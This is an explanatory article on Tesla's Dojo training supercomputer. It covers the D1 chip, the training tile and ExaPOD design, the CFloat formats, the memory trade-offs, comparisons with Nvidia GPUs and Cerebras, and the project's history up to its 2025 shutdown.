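# Tesla's Dojo supercomputer: the D1 chip, the machine built from it, and the $500 billion valuation claim

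## What was Dojo, and why did Tesla want its own training computer?

Dojo was a supercomputer that the electric-car maker Tesla designed to train the neural networks behind Full Self-Driving (FSD), its camera-based driver-assistance software. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, first mentioned the project publicly in April 2019, and the company unveiled the hardware in August 2021. It closed the project in August 2025 and restarted it around a different design in January 2026. Despite its name, FSD handles only some of the driving and, as Bellan notes in *Tesla’s Dojo, a timeline* (2025), still requires an attentive person at the wheel. Tesla expected more data and more computing power to make its cars fully self-driving, and it wanted Dojo to supply the computing power.

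### Training, inference and exaflops

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the network, a computer runs an example through it, such as a few seconds of video, compares the output with the correct answer (the label), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for the rest of the data, usually many times, and training can last for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished network. In a Tesla, a small computer behind the glovebox runs the network on live camera images, which arrive 36 times a second. Tesla planned Dojo as a data-centre computer for training.

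Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and many of those multiplications can happen at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first developed to draw images for video games, suit this task because they contain thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs used for training. When one GPU would take too long, engineers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of them, which must exchange results over a network after each step.

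Such machines are usually measured by how many arithmetic operations they can perform per second. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an exaflop is a million trillion. These figures mean little unless the number format is also given. A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less memory, so the same chip can process more of them. The lower precision is acceptable for training, though not for many scientific simulations.

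Two defensible speed figures for Tesla's main GPU cluster of 2021 differ by a factor of 22. Shapiro's *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, a post on Nvidia's blog, rated the cluster at 1.8 exaflops. RedOrbit's *Tesla Brings Supercomputer Online* calculates that figure from 720 machines with eight GPUs each, every GPU capable of 312 teraflops (trillion operations per second) with 16-bit numbers. AIwire's *With ‘Dojo’ in the Future, Tesla Reveals Its Massive Precursor Supercomputer* (2021) estimated 81.6 petaflops by Linpack, the benchmark that ranks the world's supercomputers. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and measures the speed a machine achieves on a real calculation instead of its theoretical peak.

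In August 2020 Musk promised "a truly useful exaflop at de facto FP32", meaning 32-bit numbers, in a post collected in CleanTechnica's *10 Tesla Autopilot, Full Self Driving, & Dojo Development Updates* (2020). A year later Tesla specified the ExaPOD, the planned full unit of ten cabinets, at 1.1 exaflops, but with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. In *NOT CHIPS*, McLellan (2021) compared this with the 415 petaflops of Fugaku, then the top-ranked supercomputer, but warned that Fugaku's figure was for longer numbers. At 16 bits, one ExaPOD would have had a lower peak than the Nvidia cluster Tesla already owned. The case for Dojo therefore depended on what the computing would cost and how much of the theoretical peak the machine could use.

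### The data, and the GPUs Tesla already had

Tesla collects its training data from its customers' cars. In the cycle Shapiro describes, a network runs in "shadow mode", making predictions without controlling the car while a person drives. The system logs the network's mistakes, engineers build a training set from these and other difficult scenes, and the retrained network goes back to the cars to repeat the cycle. In June 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, said one such set contained a million ten-second clips from each of a car's eight cameras, with six billion object labels that included depth and velocity. The set took up 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 million gigabytes.

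Much of Tesla's need for computing came from its move from single images to video. Its earlier networks analysed each camera frame separately. In the transcript *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), Karpathy lists questions that no single frame can answer, such as whether a car is parked or moving, and whether it is still there when a truck briefly hides it. The networks therefore had to combine input from all eight cameras and retain information from seconds earlier. Training them also required labels in three dimensions and over time. Tesla employed more than a thousand people to make labels, but came to rely on other neural networks, running in its data centres, to produce most of them. When it removed the radar sensor from its driving system in 2021, it generated over ten billion labels across two and a half million clips. As part of that work, the automatic system labelled 10,000 clips of poor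 visibility within a week, which Tesla estimated would have taken people several months.

By then Tesla had three GPU clusters. The largest had 5,760 Nvidia A100 GPUs and ten petabytes of fast storage. The storage could deliver 1.6 terabytes per second, enough to read the whole 1.5-petabyte training set in about sixteen minutes. Data Center Dynamics listed the others as a 4,032-GPU system for training and a 1,752-GPU system for automatic labelling. Together, the two training clusters had 9,792 GPUs, which is consistent with a Tesla engineer's statement at AI Day that the company was "barely shy of 10,000 GPUs".

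Tesla kept buying GPUs, and by August 2022 its main cluster had grown to 7,360. *Tesla AI Day 2022* (McLellan, 2022) reported 10,000 GPUs for training and another 4,000 for labelling. It also described a training job that used 1.4 billion video frames and took 100,000 GPU-hours. That job would take ten hours on the entire training cluster, or a month on roughly 140 GPUs. Engineers who share a cluster usually wait closer to a month.

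### Tesla's reasons for building its own

Tesla had already replaced Nvidia's hardware in its cars with its own FSD computer, which performs inference on board. Pete Bannon, a chip designer who had worked at PA Semi and then Apple, led its development and later took charge of Dojo. According to CleanTechnica (2019), Bannon asked Musk in 2016 whether he was really willing to pay for a custom system. Musk asked whether they would win, and Bannon said yes. Early tests of the FSD computer showed a 21-fold improvement in image processing. That experience gave Tesla reason to believe it might also succeed with a custom training computer.

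Ganesh Venkataramanan, who led Dojo, had worked at the processor maker AMD for nearly fifteen years before joining Tesla, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Unveils ‘D1’ Chip, Powers the World’s ‘Fastest AI Training Computer’* (2021). At AI Day in August 2021, he said Musk had asked for "a super-fast training computer" a few years earlier. Tesla wanted the best training performance, support for larger and more complex networks, and low cost and power consumption. Venkataramanan promised four times the performance of existing machines at the same cost, 1.3 times the performance per watt, and a fifth of the floor space.

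Venkataramanan's technical argument was that it is easy to add arithmetic units to a computer, very difficult to add bandwidth (the amount of data that can pass between processors each second), and extremely difficult to reduce latency (the delay before the data arrives). In a simplified example, a training step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 of exchanging results. With four times as many processors, the calculation may fall to 20 milliseconds, but if the exchange still takes 20, the whole step takes 40 and is only two and a half times as fast. His team therefore prioritized fast links between processors over almost everything else in the design.

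Musk made a broader argument to the same audience. He said GPUs were still running neural-network training "in emulation mode" because nobody had designed them for it, and that a single-purpose chip would always beat a general one. This overstated the difference, since the A100's 312 teraflops came from circuits that Nvidia had built for neural-network arithmetic. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, argued more specifically that the convolutional networks that interpret images and video use GPUs very inefficiently during training, and that Nvidia was tuning its next chips for transformers, the type of network behind language models. That would leave room for a chip suited to Tesla's work. But by August 2021 Karpathy's team was using a transformer to merge the eight camera views, so part of Tesla's workload was already moving towards the type of network that Nvidia was tuning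 its chips for.

Another reason was training speed. Musk pointed out that how fast engineers progress depends on how often they can try something, and that training a network in a couple of hours instead of a couple of days is "a big deal". This is a good reason to want more computing power, but it supports a larger GPU cluster as much as it supports Dojo.

Reducing dependence on Nvidia became a prominent aim only later; Venkataramanan did not include it among the aims he set out in 2021. By July 2023, demand for AI chips was surging, and Fortune (2023) quoted Musk as saying that Tesla would take Nvidia hardware "as fast as Nvidia will deliver it to us". A chip of its own would give Tesla a second source of supply, which would be useful even if the chip were no better than Nvidia's.

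### Could 3,000 chips repay the cost of designing them?

Designing an advanced processor costs a great deal upfront, and chipmakers recover the money by selling large numbers of chips. An ExaPOD needed only 3,000 D1 chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive*, published a week after AI Day, reported that people in the semiconductor business were asking how Dojo could be economically viable, since Tesla had also committed to exotic packaging and custom connections that it would use nowhere else.

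If a chip cost $300 million to design, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, spreading that cost over 3,000 training chips would add $100,000 to each one before Tesla had paid for any silicon. Musk expected more than a million cars to carry the in-car computer within a year of its 2019 presentation. Spread over a million cars, the same design cost would be $300 per car. The success of the in-car chip was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that a training chip would also succeed.

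SemiAnalysis nevertheless dismissed the worry. It argued that investors valued Tesla on the expectation that it would be first with a large fleet of robotaxis, a market worth trillions, and that if Dojo brought that forward by even six months, it would repay the outlay ten times over. This holds only if a lack of computing power was holding Tesla back and Dojo could provide more of it sooner than buying GPUs would. The same article gives reasons to doubt both conditions. SemiAnalysis called self-driving mainly a software problem and said many thought Mobileye, a rival without a massive supercomputer, had given the best public demonstration. It also noted that Tesla had a single tile (a module of 25 chips) working in a laboratory, but no finished system or proven software.

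In 2022 Tesla announced plans for seven ExaPODs, or 21,000 chips, which would have cut the design cost in the example to about $14,000 per chip. Musk also talked about renting out Dojo's capacity online, as Amazon Web Services does with its computers, so that outside customers would help pay for it. Both ideas required Tesla to finish the first ExaPOD.

### From the first mention to the tripped substation, 2019–2022

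Musk briefly introduced Dojo at an investor event in April 2019, calling it a "super powerful training computer" for vast amounts of video and saying there was no time to discuss it that day. In August 2020 he appealed on Twitter for engineers to join the project and said the first version was "a year or so" away. CleanTechnica's collection of his posts shows that the design existed at that point only in simulation on reprogrammable chips, at about 0.01% of the intended capability. A few days later he repeated the estimate and added that power and cooling were hard problems, as were the chips.

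A year later, on 19 August 2021, Tesla held its first AI Day, largely a recruiting event, and showed the D1 chip and the training tile. The first working tile had arrived only the week before and had run a small language model on a bench with limited cooling. When an audience member asked about scaling, Venkataramanan said the team had not yet solved the problem but was confident that it would, based on prototype hardware and models of its performance. Musk said Dojo should be operational the following year, and that it would be a success if Tesla's software team wanted to turn off the GPU cluster.

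More of the team appeared in August 2022 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. The Next Platform described their careers in an article reprinted in Climateer Investing's *AI* (2024). Emil Talpes, who presented the processor, had worked at AMD for nearly 17 years, and his fellow architect Debjit Das Sarma had worked there for almost as long. Bill Chang, the principal system engineer, had worked in IBM's chip division and then at Apple. Rajiv Kurian, who explained the wider system, had worked on autonomous cars at both Tesla and Waymo. The article remarked that, with so many AMD veterans in charge, Dojo resembled a machine AMD might have built if Tesla had asked.

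At the second AI Day, on 30 September 2022, Tesla had a cabinet on stage and was making one tile a day. An ExaPOD needs 120 tiles, so that rate would produce enough for one in four months, in line with the new target of the first quarter of 2023. Making enough for all seven would have taken more than two years. Data Center Dynamics (2022) also reported that a test of the power and cooling equipment had reached 2.3 megawatts before it tripped a local substation in San Jose, California, and prompted a call from the city. (It attributes the story to Kurian, but Electrek attributes it to Chang.) Each cabinet was to draw more than 200 kilowatts, so the test load was about that of a complete ExaPOD, although Tesla was still installing its first cabinets.

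Tesla's performance claims had meanwhile grown. The company now said that one tile matched six GPU boxes and cost less than one of them, that training runs of a month would shrink to a week, and that for automatic labelling, four Dojo cabinets could replace 72 racks holding some 4,000 GPUs. If those GPUs were A100s, their combined peak performance was nearly three times that of the four cabinets, so Dojo would have to do almost three times as much useful work per unit of peak performance. Its fast links were supposed to provide that advantage. Tesla made the comparison itself, using its own networks, and it is unclear whether the price of a tile included any of the design cost. According to Fortune, Musk said in October 2022 that he did not know whether Dojo would prove better than buying Nvidia's chips off the shelf.

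## How do the D1 chip, the training tile and the ExaPOD work?

Tesla's engineers repeated one small processor about a million times and joined each copy to its neighbours with unusually fast links, to get more useful work out of each unit of peak speed. They also left out the large memory that normally sits beside a training chip, and much of the later work on Dojo went into making up for the missing memory.

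### The core

*The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*, a set of Hot Chips 2022 slides by Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma, describes each core as a full computer with its own processor, memory and network connection. One part runs ordinary 64-bit instructions for tasks such as counting loops and working out addresses. A vector unit applies a single instruction to 64 bytes of data at once, and a matrix unit does most of the arithmetic in training. The core keeps up to four streams of instructions, called threads, in progress, so one can use the circuits while another waits for data. A typical program uses one or two threads to calculate and one or two to move data.

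The matrix unit's dimensions are 8 by 8 by 4, which allows 256 multiplications and 256 additions per clock tick, or 512 operations. At two billion ticks per second (2 GHz), the core reaches 1,024 gigaflops, the same figure Data Center Dynamics reported in 2021. This speed is for BF16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as 32-bit numbers with fewer significant digits.

Each core has 1.25 MB of SRAM, a type of memory made from the same transistors as the processor. The core can read it at 400 gigabytes per second and write to it at 270. Dojo doesn't have virtual memory, which on most processors gives each program its own set of addresses that the hardware translates into physical locations. An address on Dojo identifies a particular core and a place in its SRAM, and the software has to keep track of what is stored where. Data can also arrive out of order over the network, so a receiving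 program counts the packets before using them. Tesla left out virtual memory and guaranteed ordering because they work poorly across a million cores, but this makes it much harder for its compiler to turn a neural network into instructions for the machine.

According to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo*, the engineers wanted a core small enough for a signal to cross in one clock cycle, but large enough that the cores would not spend most of their time coordinating. Later modelling supports the size they chose. In *Theseus*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2024) searched possible designs for wafer-sized chips for language models and found that the best cores peaked at 0.5 to 1 teraflops. Dojo's core is at the top of that range.

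### The D1 chip

The D1 has 360 cores in a grid of 18 by 20, of which 354 are available to programs. The six spare cores let Tesla use chips with a few defects. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, made the D1 with its 7-nanometre process. The chip has an area of 645 square millimetres, contains 50 billion transistors and draws about 400 watts. Each bit of SRAM usually takes six transistors, so the chip's 440 MB of SRAM would account for about 21 billion transistors, more than two-fifths of the total.

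Data moves between neighbouring cores in one clock cycle, or half a nanosecond. The longest route across the grid, from corner to corner, takes 36 steps, or 18 nanoseconds. Moving to the next chip takes about 100 nanoseconds, so programmers have good reason to keep closely related work on one chip. Bandwidth falls much less between chips. Each of the D1's four edges can carry 2 terabytes per second, whereas an Nvidia A100 has 600 gigabytes per second across all its links to other GPUs, according to ALCF (2021), a presentation from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility.

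At 1.024 teraflops per core, the chip's 354 cores give a total of 362 teraflops. *The Microarchitecture of DOJO, Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* (Talpes, Sarma and colleagues, *IEEE Micro*, 2023) gives the same figure. Some accounts give 376 teraflops, but the speed of the cores favours 362, because even with all 360 cores running at 2 GHz the chip would reach only 369. The published totals for larger units are too rounded to settle the matter. Tesla gives 9 petaflops for 25 chips, which would make 9.05 at the lower figure and 9.4 at the higher.

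The D1 reaches only 22 teraflops with 32-bit numbers, so an ExaPOD of 3,000 chips would reach 66 petaflops at that precision. Musk's promise of an exaflop "at de facto FP32" holds only if training with shorter numbers counts as equivalent to training with 32-bit numbers.

### The training tile

Manufacturers normally cut a finished wafer (a disc of silicon) into chips and put each chip in its own package. Signals between chips must then leave one package, cross a circuit board and enter another, which uses energy and limits the number of connections. For Dojo, the D1s are cut from the wafer and tested, then 25 of them are arranged in a square in a single wafer-sized package. Layers of fine metal wiring connect them. This is called a fan-out package because the wiring spreads beyond the edges of each chip. Forty smaller chips handle the connections to the outside.

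Testing the chips before assembling them matters because, if only 90% were good, 25 untested chips in a square would have just a 7% chance of all being good.

Supplying power was also difficult. Chips of this kind run at around one volt, so 25 of them drawing 10 kilowatts need something like 10,000 amperes. Tesla attached the voltage regulators directly to the back of the package, so that current flows straight up into the chips. Bringing it in from the sides would waste power in the wiring and take up space that the data links need. A liquid-cooled plate removes heat from the face opposite the regulators. The complete tile draws about 15 kilowatts, because the regulators and data links also use power.

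A tile can exchange 36 terabytes per second with its surroundings, or 9 on each side, according to *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, which Chang, Kurian and colleagues presented at Hot Chips. Talpes and colleagues gave 4.5 per side at the same conference, apparently because they counted traffic in only one direction. By either count, the link between neighbouring tiles has about half the bandwidth of the links inside each tile.

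### From the tray to the ExaPOD

Six tiles, two rows of three, form a tray. Two trays go into a cabinet and ten cabinets make an ExaPOD.

| Unit | Contents | Peak speed in BF16 | SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | – | 1.024 teraflops | 1.25 MB |
| D1 chip | 354 usable cores | 362 teraflops | 440 MB |
| Training tile | 25 D1 chips | 9.05 petaflops | 11 GB |
| Tray | 6 tiles | 54 petaflops | 66 GB |
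| Cabinet | 12 tiles | 109 petaflops | 133 GB |
| ExaPOD | 120 tiles | 1.09 exaflops | 1.33 TB |

Tesla's 5,760 A100s had a combined peak of 1.8 exaflops at the same precision. An ExaPOD would have reached 60% of that, with its 3,000 chips matching about 3,480 A100s. Nvidia also lists a figure twice as high for the A100, but it applies only to networks in which a regular pattern of parameters is zero, so the lower figure is the right comparison. Each D1 was 16% faster than an A100, with slightly fewer transistors (50 billion against 54 billion) and the same generation of manufacturing. That lead alone would hardly have justified a new computer, but Tesla also expected a gain from the links and the SRAM.

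### CFloat8 and CFloat16

Computers store fractional numbers in a form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give the exponent (the power of two) and the rest, the mantissa, give the digits. More exponent bits let the format cover a wider range of sizes, and more mantissa bits make each number more precise.

Eight bits leave little room for both precision and range. In a white paper on its formats, Tesla defines two versions of CFloat8, one with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, the other with five and two. In the first version, the values between 1 and 2 are an eighth apart, so a program storing 1.4 has to round it to 1.375. In the second, they are a quarter apart, so 1.4 becomes 1.5, an error four times as large. The extra exponent bit gives the second version a far wider range. Its largest ordinary value is nearly two billion times its smallest, compared with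 about 31,000 times in the first version.

The "configurable" part is a setting called the bias, a whole number from 0 to 63 that shifts the range up or down. In the first version, a bias of 10 covers sizes from about 0.002 to 60. A bias of 31 covers roughly a billionth to 0.00003, which suits gradients better, the often tiny corrections that training makes to each parameter. The numbers in a 64-byte packet share one format, and a program can use up to 16 formats at a time.

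Tesla provides two 16-bit formats, together called CFloat16, for cases where eight bits are too few. Both have ten mantissa bits. One has a sign bit, five exponent bits and an adjustable bias. The other has no sign bit and uses that bit for a sixth exponent bit instead.

Short formats can also lose many small corrections to rounding during training. If the available values are 0.125 apart, adding 0.01 to 1 and rounding to the nearest value gives 1 every time. Dojo can use stochastic rounding, which would give 1.125 with a probability of 8% and 1 otherwise. This makes individual results less accurate, but the average over many steps is right.

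ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo AI Tile Microarchitecture* noted that Nvidia's H100 has 8-bit formats that divide their bits much as CFloat8 does. On the D1, however, CFloat8 runs no faster than BF16, though it halves the memory and bandwidth each number needs. SemiAnalysis concluded that Tesla created it mainly to fit more numbers into the chip's small memory.

### Fast memory instead of large memory

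An A100 has roughly 60 MB of cache and similar memory on the chip, and 80 GB of HBM beside it. HBM is stacked DRAM, which stores far more in a given area than SRAM but is slower to reach. The D1 has 440 MB of SRAM on the chip and no memory beside it. Together, its cores can read their SRAM at about 140 terabytes per second, roughly 90 times the 1.6 terabytes per second that ALCF lists for the HBM of the original 40 GB A100. If the data is already in the right core's SRAM, the arithmetic units should rarely have to wait for it.

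But training needs much more memory than the finished network does. In a common method, each parameter takes up 16 bytes: two for its working value, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the value, and eight for two running averages used to adjust it. A tile's 11 GB can therefore hold about 0.7 billion parameters, and one 80 GB A100 can hold five billion. If the copy and the averages were stored in Tesla's 16-bit formats instead of 32-bit ones, each parameter would take up 10 bytes and the tile could hold 1.1 billion.

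This leaves no room for activations, the intermediate results that a network must keep from each layer until it has calculated the corrections. Video produces a lot of them. For example, a layer that produces 64 values for each point on a 640-by-480 grid generates 39 MB at 16 bits. For eight cameras, the layer generates 315 MB for a single moment, and a network has many layers. A whole tile could hold 35 of these eight-camera results, with no space left for parameters.

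SemiAnalysis made this criticism a week after the 2021 launch, calling the core "woefully unequipped" with memory for its speed. The criticism concerned networks with trillions of parameters, which SemiAnalysis had first expected Dojo to handle well. Tesla's own networks were far smaller because they had to run on a car's computer. The activations were probably the more serious problem for Tesla.

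SemiAnalysis also doubted the software. Tesla said its compiler would divide a network across the cores, but did not claim to have an automatic way to place every small operation and route data between them. SemiAnalysis expected researchers to do part of this by hand and to adapt their networks to the available SRAM.

With so little memory, Tesla planned to store only one copy of a network's parameters in the entire Dojo system. GPU clusters usually use data parallelism, which gives every GPU a full copy of the network and a different share of the examples. Chang and colleagues showed how Dojo could avoid this duplication, using an example with two layers and four tiles. Each tile stores half of one layer's parameters and receives a quarter of the examples. Just before the first layer runs, the system copies both of its halves to every tile, so that each tile briefly has the whole layer.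 While the tiles calculate, the system is already sending the parameters for the second layer. For that layer, two tiles each calculate part of the result for the same examples and then add the parts together. The tiles then discard the copied parameters to free the SRAM.

This only works if the links are very fast. Moving 100 MB of parameters between two tiles at 4.5 terabytes per second takes 22 microseconds. Over a 50-gigabyte-per-second Ethernet link, it would take two milliseconds, and the arithmetic units could be idle for much of that time. *Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides some independent support for the idea. It modelled the training of the language model GPT-3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Raising the speed of the links between GPUs from 0.9 to 2 terabytes per second cut the theoretical training time by 37%.

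### Memory at the edge of the mesh

SRAM alone was not enough in practice. Byrne's *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* reports that Tesla could not at first move data fast enough to make good use of the D1s, so it designed more chips and circuit boards to help. The main addition was the Dojo Interface Processor, a card with 32 GB of HBM that plugs into an ordinary server and connects to the edge of a tile. Tesla's 2021 plans had already included interface processors.

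Each tray has 20 of these cards, five at each end of each row of tiles. They give a tray 640 GB of HBM and an ExaPOD about 13 TB. Tesla's A100 cluster had 461 TB. It used the 80 GB model of the A100, according to HotHardware's *Tesla's In-House Supercomputer Taps NVIDIA A100 GPUs For 1.8 ExaFLOPs Of Performance*. At 16 bytes per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters would need 16 TB, more than all the SRAM and HBM in an ExaPOD combined.

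The HBM's speed is a tighter limit than its capacity. Each card can read its HBM at 800 gigabytes per second, so the 20 cards supply 16 terabytes per second to 150 D1s, or 107 gigabytes per second for each chip. To stay at its peak, a D1 would have to perform about 3,400 operations for every byte it received from HBM, compared with 200 for the 40 GB A100. This comparison overstates Dojo's disadvantage when many chips need the same data, because Dojo can read a parameter once and pass it across the mesh. But each chip has its own activations, and if they overflow the SRAM, the chips will probably have to wait for data from HBM.

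Distance makes this worse because the middle tile in each row has no cards of its own and can reach HBM only through its neighbours, where the traffic competes with other data. Hu and colleagues described these transfers to the central chips as having high overhead. Zhu and colleagues found in their modelling that memory at the edge of a wafer could become the bottleneck, and their best designs stacked DRAM directly on the processors instead.

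A message that would need about 30 steps across the mesh can also leave through a card, pass through an Ethernet switch and arrive in about four. This route has much less bandwidth, so Talpes and colleagues recommended limiting system-wide traffic to synchronization and combining results.

Loading video into the machine was another constraint. Compressed video stores most frames as changes from earlier ones, so a server may have to decode many frames to get one from the middle of a clip. ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo Custom AI Supercomputer at HC34* reported that one server could prepare data fast enough for two of Tesla's networks but not for a third. Tesla designed a network card so that more servers could share this work.

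### Cerebras and the missing benchmark

The closest comparison is with Cerebras, an American company that makes a single chip out of almost an entire wafer. Its second-generation chip, the WSE-2, has about 850,000 cores, 40 GB of SRAM and a peak of 7.5 petaflops. A Dojo tile reaches 9 petaflops with about a third of the silicon, but has less than a quarter as much SRAM per petaflop. Cerebras cannot replace a faulty section of its wafer, so it uses very small cores and includes spares. Tesla avoids this problem by building each tile from tested chips, and the links between its tiles are much faster than those between Cerebras wafers. SemiAnalysis thought this would make Dojo easier to expand beyond one wafer-sized unit.

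Dojo's speeds and bandwidths are Tesla's peak specifications, and Tesla does not appear to have published an independent benchmark of the machine. Zhu and colleagues come nearest to an outside assessment. In their simulations of language-model training, their best designs outperformed Dojo by up to 46.5% for the same area of silicon, and the WSE-2 by up to 73.7%. But they took Dojo's specifications from Tesla's slides and checked their simulator only against Nvidia GPUs and another working cluster. They did not test it on a Dojo tile or on video networks like Tesla's.

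## How much of Dojo was built, and why was it stopped and restarted?

In July 2023 Tesla announced "the start of production of our Dojo training computer" to investors in its *Q2 2023 Update* (2023). Bellan noted that the meaning was unclear. "Production" could mean that Tesla was manufacturing Dojo or that people were using it for real work. The update suggests manufacturing, because it also uses "production" for car models Tesla was already making, and "pilot production" and "tooling" for those at earlier stages. Tesla didn't give the number of chips, tiles or cabinets. It also didn't say that Dojo was training FSD, only that it was "hopeful" its own hardware would meet its training needs.

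Accounts differ on when Tesla first installed Dojo. Data Center Dynamics' *Tesla loses Dojo supercomputer project lead* dates the first installation to 2022 and puts it at around 3,000 D1 chips, which would be a complete ExaPOD. Tesla's pace of one tile a day that autumn would have added only about 90 of the ExaPOD's 120 tiles by the end of the year, so the figure of 3,000 probably describes the design rather than what was installed. Electrek's *Tesla’s head of Dojo supercomputer is out, possibly over issues with next-gen* (2023) reports that the first cluster came online in the summer of 2023, after a significant delay. That December, Ludlow and Gurman (2023), in *Tesla’s push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value*, reported that Tesla had recently installed an unspecified amount of Dojo hardware at a central site in Palo Alto, California, after previously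 relying on several data centres.

### What Tesla promised

Musk announced on a July 2023 call that Tesla would spend more than $1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024 (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion*). Zachary Kirkhorn, then Tesla's chief financial officer, said on the same call that the sum covered both research and capital spending, according to notes by Teslarati. Some of the money would therefore pay for engineering work rather than machines.

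The investor update also contained a chart headed "Internal projection of Dojo compute power". Bellan describes a forecast, published by Tesla in June, that placed the company among the world's five largest owners of computing power by February 2024 and at 100 exaflops by October. On the July call, Musk moved the date for reaching 100 exaflops to the end of 2024 and made clear that the total included Nvidia GPUs. Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk claims Tesla will spend well over $1bn on Dojo supercomputer* notes that he did not give a benchmark. Musk also said that Tesla might not need Dojo at all if Nvidia could deliver enough GPUs.

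Byrne equated 100 exaflops with more than 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, the generation after the A100. That assumes a peak of 4 petaflops per H100, which the chip reaches only with 8-bit numbers and a regular pattern of zeros in the network. In ordinary BF16 its peak is about 0.99 petaflops, so 100 exaflops would take roughly 101,000 H100s. On that basis one ExaPOD, at 1.09 exaflops, equals about 1,100 H100s. This figure is not Tesla's, and it compares peak specifications rather than how fast either machine trains a real network.

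| Plan or result | In H100s | In ExaPODs |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ExaPODs, planned in 2022 | 7,700 | 7 |
| 13 exaflops, expected by the end of 2023 | 13,100 | 12 |
| 100 exaflops, expected by the end of 2024 | 101,000 | 92 |
| Dojo 1, promised for the end of 2024 | 8,000 | 7 |
| Cortex, installed by September 2025 | 81,000 | 74 |

Dojo could never have supplied most of the 100 exaflops. The 92 ExaPODs needed to reach that total would contain 276,000 D1 chips, and a budget of $1 billion would leave about $3,600 for each chip, including its share of the packaging, power supply, cooling and research. The forecast was ambitious even with GPUs. *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* (Patel and Kostovic, June 2023) estimated that Tesla had about 16,000 A100s and 4,000 older V100s in house. Their combined peak is around 5.5 exaflops, so Tesla was forecasting an eighteenfold increase in about a year and a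 half.

In January 2024 Tesla announced a further $500 million for a Dojo supercomputer in Buffalo, New York. Two days after calling Dojo a high-risk project, Musk played down the investment, writing that the sum was equivalent to a system of 10,000 H100 GPUs. That works out to $50,000 per installed GPU.

Musk made his most specific promise for the first Dojo in July 2024, when he said it would be running by the end of the year with the power of 8,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk reveals photos of Dojo D1 Supercomputer cluster* quotes him as calling this "not massive, but not trivial either." That is very close to the power of the seven ExaPODs Tesla had planned in 2022, so the target for the first-generation machine had barely changed. Musk's photographs show that a Dojo cluster existed by July 2024, but Tesla does not appear to have announced that it ever reached the equivalent of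 8,000 H100s.

### Did Dojo train the software in the cars?

Musk said in January 2024 that Dojo "is working" and was "doing training jobs". He did not say which jobs. Tesla trains many networks that never reach a car, including experiments and the large networks that label video automatically, and Dojo may have been training any of these.

Tesla does not appear to have publicly linked any released version of FSD to training on Dojo. TechCrunch's *The rise and fall of Elon Musk's AI supercomputer* (2025) noted that Tesla did not credit the machine with its progress in self-driving, and that Musk and the company had largely stopped talking about it in the year before the shutdown. Some FSD training may still have run on Dojo, but Tesla had every reason to publicize a success, and its silence suggests that Dojo contributed little.

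### A new leader, a "long shot" and 81,000 H100s

Venkataramanan left Tesla in November 2023, after five years in charge of Dojo, and Bannon took over. Ludlow and Gurman reported the change for Bloomberg on 7 December but could not learn the reason. Electrek had already heard that Tesla had let Venkataramanan go, and that people inside the company blamed this on the second-generation chip, Dojo 2, not meeting expectations. Electrek had held the story back because it had only one source, and the explanation remains a rumour.

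Seven weeks later Musk told investors that Tesla was "pursuing the dual path of Nvidia and Dojo". He called Dojo "a long shot" that was worth taking because the payoff could be very high. He also mentioned plans for Dojo 1.5, Dojo 2 and Dojo 3.

Tesla added Nvidia GPUs much faster than it built Dojo. In September 2023 Musk wrote that a lack of training compute was limiting Tesla, and that Nvidia and Dojo would fix it. Sustainable Tech Partner's *Tesla AI Strategy* records that by April 2024 he said Tesla was "no longer training constrained". It had 35,000 H100s working and expected about 85,000 by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis had justified the cost of Dojo in 2021 on the assumption that it would bring self-driving forward. Once GPUs had relieved the shortage, a late Dojo could no longer do that just by adding capacity and would have to be cheaper than GPUs.

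Musk estimated in June 2024 that Tesla would buy $3 billion to $4 billion of Nvidia hardware that year, according to Teslarati, several times the annual rate of the Dojo budget. Tesla had just let two other Musk companies, X and xAI, take some of its Nvidia chips because, he said, it had nowhere to put them. It was extending its Texas factory to house Cortex, a cluster of 50,000 H100s for FSD training. In October 2024, Data Center Dynamics' *Tesla claims 50k GPU cluster will be live by end of month* reported that Tesla expected to have all 50,000 deployed within days. The outlet believed the project was behind schedule, though Tesla's finance chief said the cluster had come into use ahead of schedule.

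Cortex had reached 81,000 H100 equivalents by the end of September 2025, according to the quarterly update attached to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). Its peak performance was then roughly that of 74 ExaPODs. If Tesla had completed all seven ExaPODs it planned in 2022, they would have added less than a tenth to that.

### The shutdown of August 2025

On 23 July 2025 Musk was still discussing future versions of Dojo with investors. Tesla expected Dojo 2 to reach scale in 2026, according to TechCrunch. But Musk said he wanted Dojo 3 and AI6, a chip Tesla was planning for its cars and robots, to become "basically the same chip". The same month Tesla signed a $16.5 billion agreement, running to 2033, for Samsung to make AI6 in Texas.

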